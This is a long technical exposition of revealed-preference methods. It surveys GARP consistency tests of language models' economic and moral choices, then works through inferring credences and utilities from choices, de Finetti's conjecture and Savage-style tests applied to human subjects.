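The redrawn records come from a different check, in which Chen and colleagues pooled the model's actual answers and built 10,000 artificial records, each made of 25 choices drawn at random from the pool. They did the same with the people's answers. The mixed human records almost always violated GARP because different people want different things. The model's rarely did, so its answers must have followed much the same pattern in every run. The researchers had also set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero. A hundred such runs are much closer to one agent answering many questions than to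 a hundred agents.

The model's scores also depended heavily on the format of the task. In one variant, the researchers stated how many points a unit of each good cost instead of how many units a point would buy. The budgets were the same, but the average score fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for sharing and 0.894 for food. The score for sharing was slightly below the average for random choosers. In another variant, the model picked from a list of 11 options on the budget line, and its average scores ranged from 0.780 to 0.908. People also became less consistent in both variants, at least for risk and time, but their scores fell by less.

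### Later tests

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged between 0.994 and 1.000. Two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged between 0.953 and 0.994. Picking from a list, this time of 21 options, no longer lowered the two larger models' scores, but it reduced Llama's average for risk to 0.853 and Qwen's to 0.902. Putting all 25 tasks in a single prompt lowered the small models' scores even more, and Qwen's average for risk fell to 0.739.

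Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of various ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect on the index. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported an effect when OpenAI's o1-mini was assigned professional roles. The average index was 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist.

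Wen's result is weak evidence that roles make a model inconsistent. An agent without a specialist role had an index of 0.916 but still produced 99 violations, almost as many as the economist's 100. The paper also gives GPT-3.5's average in the earlier study as 0.873, which doesn't match the figures Chen and colleagues reported. The index of 0.127 is suspiciously low, since random choosers scored far higher on Chen and colleagues' budgets. To score that badly on those budgets, an agent would have to systematically favour the worse bargain. A model with stable aims could do that if it misread the prices.

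Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the method to moral questions. In October 2024, 39 models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. Each model answered freely in one round, then had to choose one of 100 combinations of ratings in each of 160 further rounds. A linear constraint served as a budget, so moving one rating in a given direction limited how far the others could move. Seror chose constraints that cross many times, which makes it hard for a random chooser to pass the consistency test.

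The highest index was 0.417, for a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so no model came close to 1. These scores probably understate the models' consistency, because the 100 combinations were a random sample of those that met the constraint, and a model's favourite combination was often missing. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 random choosers facing the same lists. Seven models, with indices from 0.333 to 0.417, scored higher than at least 95% of their random choosers. About two of the 39 would be expected to do so by chance, so there is some evidence of structure, but only in a minority of models. GPT-4 scored 0.200, lower than about 97% of its random choosers.

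Some models did not choose based on the options' content. Several picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to choosing at random because the lists were in random order. Mistral Medium added to one answer that "this is just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences."

The results vary widely, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. The near-perfect scores come from tasks that involve dividing a budget between two goods. Seror's models did much worse when they had to weigh five moral statements at once.

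### A stable utility or a simple rule

A model might score close to 1 because it has a stable utility for meat, tomatoes and money, or because it follows a simple rule that ignores what the goods are. For example, an agent that always spends half its points on each of two goods never violates GARP, whatever the budgets, because it buys the same bundles as an agent whose utility is the product of the two quantities.

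To test whether GPT-3.5's answers merely clustered in certain places, Chen and colleagues checked whether it bought relatively less of a good when the good's relative price rose. The correlation between relative quantity and relative price was between −0.95 and −0.99, stronger than for people. This doesn't rule out a fixed split of the budget, because an agent that always spends 50 points on meat also gets less meat when meat is expensive, and its correlation is −1.

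Their estimates of the model's preferences suggest a slightly more elaborate rule. They fitted a utility function with two parameters, one for the weight on each good and one for how readily the agent concentrates its spending on the good that a point buys more of. The first was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and the second between 0.47 and 0.52. If both are exactly 0.5, the agent maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two quantities by dividing its points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. For example, if a point buys 0.8 kilos of meat or 0.2 kilos of tomatoes, it spends 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes.

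GPT-3.5 may therefore have been splitting its points in roughly the ratio of the two numbers in the question. When the researchers asked how it would divide points that were worth $0.80 to itself or $0.20 to a stranger, one of its replies was 80 and 20. Otherwise, it happened to have almost the same tastes about meat and tomatoes as about money now and later, or money for itself and for a stranger. Its estimated preferences also stayed the same whether the researchers told it to act as a young child or an elderly person, which again fits a numerical rule better than a set of tastes.

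The two explanations predict the same purchases on the original budgets. Afriat's theorem implies that any rule that satisfies GARP also maximizes some utility function, so no index calculated from those purchases can separate them. The observer needs new questions for which the explanations predict different choices. One option would be to quote tomatoes in grams instead of kilos, which changes the numbers but not the food. Another is to state prices in points per unit. When this was tried, GPT-3.5's consistency dropped sharply.

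Chen and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to familiar phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format was unfamiliar, and to all-or-nothing answers when it was given a list. Always splitting 50-50 would have scored 1, so that can't explain the low scores. The model must have departed from an even split often enough to make its choices inconsistent.

Newer models are harder to judge. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept their high scores when choosing from a list, so they weren't relying on a rule as fragile as GPT-3.5's. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on forced choices between assets, each described by its expected return and its risk. The models ranked the assets almost perfectly consistently, but adding a clearly worse third asset or reordering the options could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original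 two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't. This pattern requires more than a fixed split, since the models had to trade return against risk, but it falls short of a stable utility that fixes the strength of each preference.

The difference would matter a lot if developers trained models to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using one minus the index as a training penalty, with budgets in many contexts and several wordings of each problem. Varying the wording would expose a rule that depends on how prices are quoted, but a model could still reduce the penalty to zero by splitting every budget in half. Because a perfectly consistent model could have terrible aims, the paper recommends combining the penalty with other training signals.

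Even if a high GARP score does reflect a stable utility, it reflects only how the agent ranks bundles, and the differences in utility between bundles may still be incoherent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers.

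A high score also does not determine a model's credences, and the choices may come from a simple rule instead. A model that always puts 70% of its budget into an asset that pays if it rains, and 30% into one that pays if it stays dry, has an index of 1. It may assign rain a high probability, or value money more when it rains. It may also put 70% into whichever asset the question mentions first, and have no beliefs about the weather.

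## The set of credences and utilities that fit the same choices

GARP can't separate credences from utilities because it assumes nothing about how the two combine. An observer who assumes expected utility theory, which specifies how they combine, can turn each choice into an inequality and then work out which credences and utilities satisfy all the inequalities. This is easiest when the utilities are already known.

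### Credences when the utilities are known

Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to money, at least for small sums, and a seller offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. If *p* is the agent's credence in rain, the ticket is worth 10*p* dollars to it. Accepting the ticket at a given price then sets a lower limit on *p*, and refusing it sets an upper limit.

| Price of the ticket | Answer | What it implies | Range of *p* so far |
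|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | refuses | *p* ≤ 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| $2.00 | buys | *p* ≥ 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| $3.50 | refuses | *p* ≤ 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| $4.00 | refuses | *p* ≤ 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| $2.80 | buys | *p* ≥ 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.35 |

The fourth offer was a waste of a question, since an agent that refuses to pay $3.50 will also refuse to pay $4.

The range depends heavily on the assumption about money. If the agent minds losing a dollar twice as much as it enjoys gaining one, the same five answers imply a credence between 0.44 and 0.52, which doesn't overlap with the earlier range.

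An observer can avoid this problem by using chances instead of prices. The agent chooses between a prize if it rains and a 28% chance of the same prize. If it chooses the bet on rain, its credence in rain is at least 0.28, however much it values the prize. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) defines upper and lower limits on credences through choices of this kind. The observer still has to assume that the agent believes the stated chance.

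The same approach works with any number of states. If the agent chooses act *a* over act *b*, then

Σ *p*(s) × [*u*(*a*, s) − *u*(*b*, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states s, *p*(s) is the agent's credence in s, and *u*(*a*, s) is the utility of what *a* yields in s. When the utilities are known, the terms in square brackets are just numbers, so the inequality is linear in the credences. With three states, all the possible credences form a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line. What remains is a polygon. With more states it is a *polytope*, the equivalent shape in higher dimensions.

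A polytope is *convex*, which means here that if two credence functions fit the record, any weighted average of them does too. Linear programming can quickly find the highest and lowest credences in any event that are consistent with the record, or show that no credences fit.

If the agent knows the chances and the observer wants to infer its utilities, each choice gives a linear inequality on the utilities, so the set of utilities that fit the choices is also convex.

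### Which of two events is likelier

Sometimes the observer asks only which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on, as Savage did with the eggs. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the example of a game show with a car behind one of three doors, a, b and c. The contestant thinks the car is more likely to be behind a than b, and behind b than c, but has no further opinion.

The credences that fit these two comparisons form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The credence in a can be anything from 1/3 to 1. All these credences make "a or c" at least as likely as "b or c", so the observer can predict how the contestant would compare those two events. Some make a likelier than "b or c" and others don't, so the observer has to ask the contestant about that comparison.

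Suppose the contestant answers that "b or c" is likelier than a. We can now rank every event, from least to most likely: c, b, a, "b or c", "a or c", "a or b". The observer has no comparisons left to ask about, but still doesn't know the exact credences. The credence in a lies between 1/3 and 1/2, in b between 1/4 and 1/2, and in c between 0 and 1/3. For example, credences in a, b and c of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 produce the same ranking as 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, although c is much less likely than b under the first set and almost as likely as b under the second.

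To narrow the range further, the observer has to bring in other events, such as the coin tosses that Savage's sixth condition makes available.

### De Finetti's conjecture

Some rankings of events also cannot be reproduced with any credences. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions that a ranking should meet. It must be complete and transitive. The certain event must be likelier than the impossible event, and no event can be less likely than the impossible one. Adding the same states to two events that both exclude them must not change which is likelier. For example, if the contestant thinks a is likelier than b, they must also think "a or c" is likelier than "b or c".

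Any ranking that comes from credences meets these conditions. De Finetti conjectured that the converse is also true when there are finitely many states. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, traces the conjecture to a reply de Finetti wrote in 1949 to George Polya, who thought numbers should play little role in modelling belief.

The conjecture holds for up to four states, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five in 1959. In *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, Conder and Slinko (2004) describe how to construct such rankings of events by starting from credences that make some events equally likely and then breaking the ties inconsistently.

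An urn holds 36 balls, with 4 marked a, 8 marked b, 5 marked c, 9 marked d and 10 marked e. Someone will draw one ball. An agent ranks events by how many balls they contain. Four pairs of events tie, and the agent breaks those ties as follows.

| Event the agent thinks likelier | Event it thinks less likely | Balls in each |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | 9 |
| b or c | a or d | 13 |
| a or e | c or d | 14 |
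| a, c or d | b or e | 18 |

The only other ties come from adding the same letters to both sides of one of these pairs, and the agent breaks each of them the same way as the original pair. Its ranking therefore meets all of de Finetti's conditions.

However, no credences fit it. The first three comparisons imply *p*(d) > *p*(a) + *p*(c), *p*(b) + *p*(c) > *p*(a) + *p*(d), and *p*(a) + *p*(e) > *p*(c) + *p*(d). Adding these inequalities and cancelling common terms gives *p*(b) + *p*(e) > *p*(a) + *p*(c) + *p*(d), which contradicts the fourth comparison.

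Snow uses bets to explain what is wrong with such a ranking. Suppose the agent receives a $1 bet on each event in the left column and gives up a $1 bet on each event in the middle column. The four bets it receives pay $2 in total if the ball is a, c or d, and $1 if it is b or e. The four bets it gave up would have paid the same, so the agent gained nothing overall, even though it thinks it got the better side of every exchange.

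Dana Scott's *cancellation condition* of 1964 rules out every contradiction of this kind. Suppose we pair the events on two lists, and each state belongs to as many events on the first list as on the second. If the agent thinks each event on the first list is at least as likely as its partner, the condition requires it to think the two events in each pair are equally likely. Some credence function reproduces the ranking exactly if and only if the ranking satisfies this condition, completeness, and de Finetti's conditions on the certain and impossible events.

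Konek also proves a version that doesn't require a complete ranking. It guarantees that some credence function respects every comparison the agent has made, strict or not. This version is more useful to an observer, who rarely has a complete ranking.

If the record consists of forced choices, the agent may have been indifferent. The four choices in the table then fit some credences, but only those that make the two options in each pair equal. This fixes the agent's credence in d at exactly 1/4, while its credence in a can still be anything from 0 to 1/4. An observer who gets an exact number from four yes-or-no answers should suspect that the answers are inconsistent. To check, the observer could offer the same choices again but pay a cent less on the bets the agent took. If the agent still takes them, no credences fit.

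Contradictions that involve more comparisons are harder to spot. Conder and Slinko found a ranking with seven states in which any six comparisons are compatible, but some set of seven is not. This refuted a conjecture by Peter Fishburn, which implied that six comparisons are always enough to expose a contradiction among seven states. An observer should therefore check all the inequalities together, which is easy with linear programming, instead of testing small groups of answers.

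### When credence and utility are both unknown

If the observer knows neither the credences nor the utilities, each inequality contains products of two unknowns, a credence and a utility, so the set of credences and utilities that fit the choices need not be convex.

Suppose an agent can receive nothing, a middle prize or the best prize. Let the utilities of these outcomes be 0, *m* and 1, with *m* between 0 and 1, and let *p* be the agent's credence in an event E. We assume each prize is worth the same whether or not E happens. We can then represent every possible agent as a point in a square, with *p* on the horizontal axis and *m* on the vertical.

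The observer first offers a choice between the middle prize for certain and a bet that yields the best prize if E happens and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the bet. The bet has expected utility *p* and the middle prize has utility *m*, so *m* ≤ *p*. This rules out the half of the square above the diagonal.

The observer then offers the same bet against an act that yields the middle prize if E happens and the best prize otherwise. This time the agent refuses the bet. The act it takes has expected utility *pm* + (1 − *p*), so

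*pm* + (1 − *p*) ≥ *p*, which means that *m* ≥ 2 − 1/*p*.

If *p* is at most 1/2, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the second answer adds no constraint on *m*. For higher credences, the two answers restrict *m* to a narrow range. At *p* = 0.8, for example, *m* must be between 0.75 and 0.8.

But for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, some *m* fits. The gap between the upper and lower limits on *m* is *p* − (2 − 1/*p*), which equals (1 − *p*)²/*p* and is positive. The two answers therefore rule out no credence in this range, although they limit which values of *m* fit each one.

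The set is not convex, so the average of two credence-utility pairs that fit the choices may not fit them. An agent with *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0 could have made both choices, and so could an agent with *p* = 1 and *m* = 1. An agent at the midpoint, with *p* = 0.75 and *m* = 0.5, would have made the second choice differently, because the act taken has expected utility 0.625 and the refused bet has 0.75.

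For the third question, the observer offers a choice between the best prize if E happens and the best prize if E doesn't happen, with nothing otherwise in each case. The agent bets against E, so 1 − *p* ≥ *p*, and *p* is at most 1/2 whatever *m* is.

| Answers so far | Area of the square that still fits | Range of *p* | Range of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| First | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
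| First and second | 0.193 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

(The area is only a rough measure of progress, since it treats equal steps in *p* and *m* as equally important.)

The third answer removes less of the square than either of the others, but it is the only one that limits *p* independently of utility. Both options in the third question use the same two prizes, so the difference between the prizes' utilities multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The first two questions involve a third prize, so their answers limit credence and utility only jointly.

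The order of the questions also matters. An agent whose credence in E is at most 1/2 will always refuse the bet in the second question, so an observer who had asked the third question first could have skipped the second.

Questions that link credence to utility can still narrow both when there are enough of them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, give an example with three states and a middle prize of unknown utility *u*. Among other things, the agent's preferences imply that

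*p*₁ < *p*₃*u* < *p*₂ < *p*₃ < *u*.

The credences *p*₂ and *p*₃ are each less than *u*, and *p*₁ is less than *p*₃*u*, so *p*₁ is less than *u*². Since the three credences sum to 1, *u*² + 2*u* must be greater than 1, which means that *u* is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The preferences together therefore set a lower bound on the middle prize's utility, even though none of them compares that prize with a known chance of the best one.

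### Sets with gaps

The set that fits can also be *disconnected*, which means that it consists of separate pieces. Two choices are enough to produce this. Keep the first choice from the last example, so *m* ≤ *p*, but replace the second with the following:

- The agent takes an act that yields the middle prize if E happens and a 10% chance of the best prize otherwise.
- It refuses an act that yields a 60% chance of the best prize if E happens and nothing otherwise.

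The second choice implies that *pm* + 0.1(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.6*p*, so *m* ≥ 0.7 − 0.1/*p*. This is compatible with *m* ≤ *p* only if *p* is at most 0.2 or at least 0.5. In the first case *m* is also at most 0.2, and in the second it is also at least 0.5.

The choices therefore have two quite different explanations. The agent may think E unlikely, in which case it took the act in the second choice mainly for the 10% chance of the best prize if E didn't happen. Or it may think E at least as likely as not and like the middle prize at least nearly as much as a 60% chance of the best one. A credence of 0.35 fits neither. The first choice would limit *m* to at most 0.35, and the act it took in the second would then have an expected utility of at most 0.1875, compared with 0.21 for the act it refused.

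Reporting only that *p* is between 0 and 1 would include credences between 0.2 and 0.5, which the agent can't have. An observer who knows about this gap and then learns that *p* is more than 0.2 can conclude that it is at least 0.5.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a more extreme result about two people who have different credences and different utilities but agree in preferring one prize to another. Suppose an observer learns every strict preference that the two people share, including preferences between acts that yield lotteries with known chances. Only two pairs of credences and utilities fit these shared preferences, the first person's and the second's, so no compromise between them fits.

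We can see why with numbers from one of their examples. The first person has *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.1, and the second has *p* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.4. The natural compromise is *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.25. One act, A, yields the middle prize if E happens and a 5% chance of the best prize otherwise. Another act, B, yields a 50% chance of the best prize if E happens and nothing otherwise.

| | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
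|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Second person | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Compromise | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Both people prefer A, but B ranks higher under the compromise. According to the theorem, every other compromise also conflicts with some preference that both people share.

The theorem matters for a single agent too, because an observer who knows only some of its preferences is in the same position as one who knows only what two people agree on. In both cases the preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that they leave some pairs of acts unranked. (An agent might also have incomplete preferences because it has no view about some pairs, which is a separate matter.)

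Much work on uncertain beliefs assumes convexity, even though it can easily fail. Seidenfeld and colleagues explain that the assumption is justified when either the credences or the utilities are fully determinate. In the square, fixing *m* leaves either a single interval of values for *p* or none. The gaps and curves appear only when both *p* and *m* can vary.

### Where the curves come from

The sets are less complicated than they look. Nau shows that they come from cutting a simple shape with a curved surface.

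In the examples with one event E, expected utilities depend on *p*, *m* and their product *pm*. If we treat the product as a third unknown, *x*, every answer becomes a linear inequality. The second answer in the first example, *pm* + (1 − *p*) ≥ *p*, becomes *x* ≥ 2*p* − 1. The points (*p*, *m*, *x*) that fit the record therefore form a convex polytope.

Most of those points don't describe an agent of the kind we assumed, because for such an agent *x* has to equal *p* times *m*. The points that meet this condition form a saddle-shaped surface, and the identified set is the part of that surface inside the polytope. A straight line between two points on the surface usually leaves it, so the average of two points in the set can fall outside the set. If the polytope contains two parts of the saddle but not the part between them, the set has a gap.

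Points off the surface can also describe agents. Halfway between (0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is (0.75, 0.5, 0.5), where *x* is 0.5 although *p* times *m* is only 0.375. This point describes an agent who has a credence of 0.75 in E and values the middle prize at 2/3 if E happens and at 0 if it doesn't. That agent would have made both original choices, but we excluded it by assuming that a prize is worth the same whether or not E happens.

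Nau's construction works for any finite number of states and outcomes. The observer assigns an unknown to each pair of a state and an outcome, equal to the credence in the state times the utility of the outcome. Each answer gives a linear inequality in these unknowns. The observer finds the polytope of points that satisfy all the inequalities, then keeps only the points that are products of a credence function and a utility function. If no points remain, the answers are inconsistent under the assumptions.

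An observer can skip the last step, which is the hard one, and work with the whole polytope. This makes the computation much easier but the results less precise. In an example from Nau with three states, one act has an expected utility of at least 0.564 for every genuine pair of credences and utilities that fits the answers. The whole polytope gives a lower bound of only 0.5, which is still correct but weaker than the answers allow.

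The distinction also affects how much an observer can learn from one more answer. Nau's earlier version of *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2003) returns to the two people, one with *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.1 and the other with *p* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.4. Suppose the observer knows all their shared preferences and then learns that the middle prize is worth at least 0.11. That excludes the first person, so *m* must be exactly 0.4. Nau shows that applying the usual conditions on preferences repeatedly raises the lower limit on *m* from 0.11 to 0.135, then to 0.202, 0.299, 0.365 and so on, approaching 0.4. If the observer also learned that *m* was at most 0.39, no values of *p* and *m* would fit.

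### Why separate ranges lose information

Summarizing a joint set with one range for the credence and another for the utility can lose information about which pairs fit the choices. In the first example, two answers rule out about four fifths of the square, but the separate ranges for *p* and *m* still run from 0 to 1, just as they did before the observer asked anything.

The missing information becomes useful once the observer learns something else. Suppose they learn *m* from separate questions that compare the middle prize with known chances of the best one. The first two answers then limit *p* to between *m* and 1/(2 − *m*).

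| Utility of the middle prize | Credences in E that fit the first two answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

If the observer learns that the middle prize is worth 0.8, they also learn the agent's credence to within about three percentage points. Someone who had only the separate ranges for credence and utility would still know nothing about the credence.

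Separate ranges for *p* and *m* can also include combinations that the choices rule out. After all three answers, *p* and *m* are each between 0 and 0.5, but half of the combinations in these ranges don't fit the answers. For example, an agent with *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.4 would have taken the middle prize in the first question.

Nau notes that some earlier work represented incomplete preferences with a set of credences and a separate set of utilities, allowing every pairing of the two. He finds no compelling basis for this in conditions on preferences, but points out that it arises naturally when someone assesses credences and utilities independently. If each question concerns only credences or only utilities, the answers don't restrict how the two pair up, so separate ranges for *p* and *m* lose no information about how they are related. The survey *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences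 as Incomplete* (2018) describes a later theory by Galaabaatar and Karni that instead uses a set of credence-utility pairs, as Seidenfeld and colleagues' theory does.

With dozens of states and outcomes, nobody can draw the joint set, but an observer can still publish the inequalities themselves so that others can add new answers to them. The observer can also use the set to predict a choice the agent hasn't made yet, by finding the largest and smallest difference in expected utility between the two options across all the pairs that fit. If one option is better for every pair, the record already determines the choice, even if the agent's credences and utilities remain uncertain. If the better option depends on the pair, it is worth asking the agent to choose, because the answer would rule out some of the pairs.

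## Testing for one credence function and one utility scale

An agent's purchases of uncertain sums of money can reveal more about its credences than its choices among a few fixed prizes. Suppose the agent has tokens to spend on dollars paid only if it rains and dollars paid only if it stays dry. GARP treats these as two unrelated goods, like rice and beans. But an agent that maximizes expected utility has a single credence in rain and a single utility function for money, and both must fit everything it buys. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the exact conditions a finite record of purchases must meet for such a credence and utility function to exist.

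They assume that utility is concave, so each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the one before. Such an agent is *risk-averse*, meaning it never prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's average payout for certain.

### What one purchase reveals

In record (d), the agent makes two purchases. Each pair lists rain first.

| Price of a dollar, in tokens | Dollars bought |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
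| (1, 1) | (4, 5) |

The record satisfies GARP. The agent could have afforded (3, 1) when it bought (4, 5), but it could not have afforded (4, 5) when it bought (3, 1), because (4, 5) would have cost 13 tokens at the first prices and the agent spent only 7.

When the agent bought (3, 1), it could instead have given up 50 cents in rain for an extra dollar in dry weather, leaving it with (2.5, 2). That trade narrows the gap between the two payments, so a risk-averse agent should want it unless it lowers the average payout. If the agent's credence in rain were below 2/3, the trade would have raised the average. The agent didn't make the trade, so its credence must be at least 2/3.

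When the agent bought (4, 5), it could have had $4.50 in either state for the same price. If its credence in rain were above 1/2, the constant $4.50 would have raised its average payout and removed the risk. Its credence in rain must therefore be at most 1/2, so no single credence fits both purchases.

The same reasoning works at any prices. Let c₁ be the price of a dollar in rain and c₂ the price of a dollar in dry weather. An agent that buys more dollars in rain than in dry weather has a credence in rain of at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂), and an agent that buys fewer has a credence of at most that. One purchase therefore bounds the agent's credence, even if the observer knows only that the agent's utility is increasing and concave.

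The exception is an agent that buys the same number of dollars in both states. A cautious enough agent would do this whatever its credence. If it does so every time, its choices fit expected utility theory perfectly but reveal nothing about its credence.

### How the unknowns cancel

Let *p*ₛ be the agent's credence in state s, and let *u*′(xₛ) be its *marginal utility* there, which is roughly the utility of one more dollar when it already has xₛ. If the agent buys some dollars in every state, then

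*p*ₛ × *u*′(xₛ) = λ × cₛ.

As in Afriat's inequalities, λ is the utility of a little more to spend, here one more token. The left side is the expected utility of one more dollar in state s, and the right side is the utility of the tokens it costs. If the left side were larger, the agent should have bought more.

The observer sees the payments and the prices but not the credences, the marginal utilities or λ. Since λ is the same in both states of a single purchase, dividing one state's equation by the other's removes it. The purchase of (3, 1) gives

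*p*₁*u*′(3) / *p*₂*u*′(1) = 2,

and the purchase of (4, 5) gives

*p*₂*u*′(5) / *p*₁*u*′(4) = 1.

Multiplying these two equations removes the credences as well:

[*u*′(3)/*u*′(1)] × [*u*′(5)/*u*′(4)] = 2.

Marginal utility never rises with money if utility is concave, so neither fraction can exceed 1 and their product can't be 2.

Echenique and Saito's axiom, the *strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility* (SARSEU), covers every contradiction of this kind. It concerns any list of pairs of payments from the record that meets three conditions:

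1. In each pair, the payment on the left is larger than the payment on the right.
2. Each state appears on the left as often as on the right.
3. Each purchase appears on the left as often as on the right.

For each pair, the observer divides the price of a dollar on the left by the price of a dollar on the right. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1. The second condition cancels the credences, and the third cancels the λs. In record (d), the pairs are 3 and 1, from the first purchase, and 5 and 4, from the second, and the product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2.

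Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies SARSEU if and only if it fits some credence function, with a positive credence in every state, and some increasing, concave utility function.

### Finding the credences that fit

Pairs can appear more than once on a list, so even a short record produces infinitely many lists. An observer can avoid checking them by taking logarithms of the original equations:

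log *p*ₛ + log *u*′(xₛ) = log λ + log cₛ.

The unknowns now appear only in sums, and the requirement that larger payments have no higher marginal utility is still a simple inequality. Linear programming can therefore decide whether a solution exists in time polynomial in the size of the record. Logarithms don't help in the same way with choices between acts, because an expected utility is a sum of products.

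The same equations give the range of credences that fit a record. In record (e), the agent buys (2, 3) at prices (4, 1) and (5, 1) at prices (1, 1). The first purchase alone implies that its credence in rain is at most 4/5, and the second alone implies that it is at least 1/2.

Together, the two purchases rule out more credences than they do separately. Suppose the credence is 0.6. The purchase of (2, 3) then implies that marginal utility is 4 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7, times as high at $2 as at $3. The purchase of (5, 1) implies that it is only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as high at $1 as at $5. These can't both be true, because marginal utility can't fall more between $2 and $3 than it does over the whole range from $1 to $5. The contradiction disappears when the credence reaches 2/3, where both ratios equal 2, so the record fits credences from 2/3 to 4/5.

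With two states, the credences that fit such purchases always form a single interval, because the constraints are linear in the logarithms. Gaps can arise with choices between a few prizes.

### Utility that isn't concave

Some records fail SARSEU only because the agent sometimes likes risk. In the online appendix to *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2014) describe an agent that buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (10, 1) at prices (1.1, 2). Dollars in the first state are more expensive the second time, yet the agent buys ten times as many of them and fewer dollars in the second state. No concave utility function fits these choices. But the agent may have a credence of 1/3 in the first state and value the tenth dollar twice as much as any other, perhaps because something it wants costs $10.

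Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) developed a test that doesn't assume concavity. The observer lists every amount in the record, plus zero, and forms a grid of all the bundles made from those amounts. The observer then looks for credences and increasing utilities under which each purchase is at least as good as every affordable bundle on the grid, and strictly better than those that cost less than the purchase. If these numbers exist, then with the same credences, some increasing utility function makes each purchase at least as good as every affordable bundle, including those off the grid. The function can stay almost flat between listed amounts and rise steeply just before the next one, so amounts in between are hardly worth more than the listed amount below them.

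The grid for record (d) contains the amounts 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. At prices (1, 1), the agent could have bought (5, 4) instead of (4, 5), so it must consider dry weather at least as likely as rain. Given that belief, it must find (1, 5) at least as good as (5, 1), which is better than (3, 1). But at prices (2, 1), it chose (3, 1) when it could have bought (1, 5). This choice contradicts expected utility theory whether or not the agent's utility is concave.

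*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito 2021) points out that this method is harder to use on long records when the credences are unknown. Each comparison then multiplies an unknown credence by an unknown utility. With only two states, the observer can avoid this product of unknowns by trying many credences one at a time and solving a linear program for each.

### How people do on the test

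Echenique and colleagues gave 127 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, two tasks of 20 budgets each. For each budget, the students divided 100 tokens between two accounts that paid out in different events, without knowing how likely each event was. In one task, the event depended on the colour of a chip from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions. In the other, students saw 300 periods of a simulated stock price, and the event depended on whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next 200 periods.

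The researchers made the test more demanding by dividing the three states in two ways. For half the budgets in the chip task, one account paid if the chip was blue and the other if it was yellow or red. For the rest, one paid if the chip was blue or yellow and the other if it was red. A student's credences had to fit both sets of choices. The researchers also gave the stock task to a sample of US adults, with payments ten times as large for four participants chosen at random. Their main analysis covers the 501 who used a desktop or laptop computer.

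| | Students, stock price | Students, chips | US adults, stock price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit some utility function (GARP) | 58% | 67% | 44% |
| Passed a basic check for credences | 48% | 62% | 40% |
| Fit expected utility with concave utility | 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The basic check in the second row comes mainly from work by the economist Larry Epstein. People fail it if they buy more of the more expensive kind of dollar on one budget, then buy more of the other kind on a budget where that kind costs at least as much. Record (d) fails it. The check also required people to put at least as much money on "blue or yellow" as on blue alone when the prices and budget were the same, and likewise for the equivalent stock events. Passing is necessary for having stable credences but doesn't prove that someone has them.

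The expected utility test is exact, so a slip on one budget can be enough to fail it, but small slips don't explain these results. The researchers calculated how far they would have to distort the prices to make each record fit. For the students' stock task, they would have had to distort relative prices by an average factor of about 2.5 between some pairs of budgets. About nine in ten students tended to buy less of whatever became more expensive, but their purchases didn't respond to prices in the way the theory requires.

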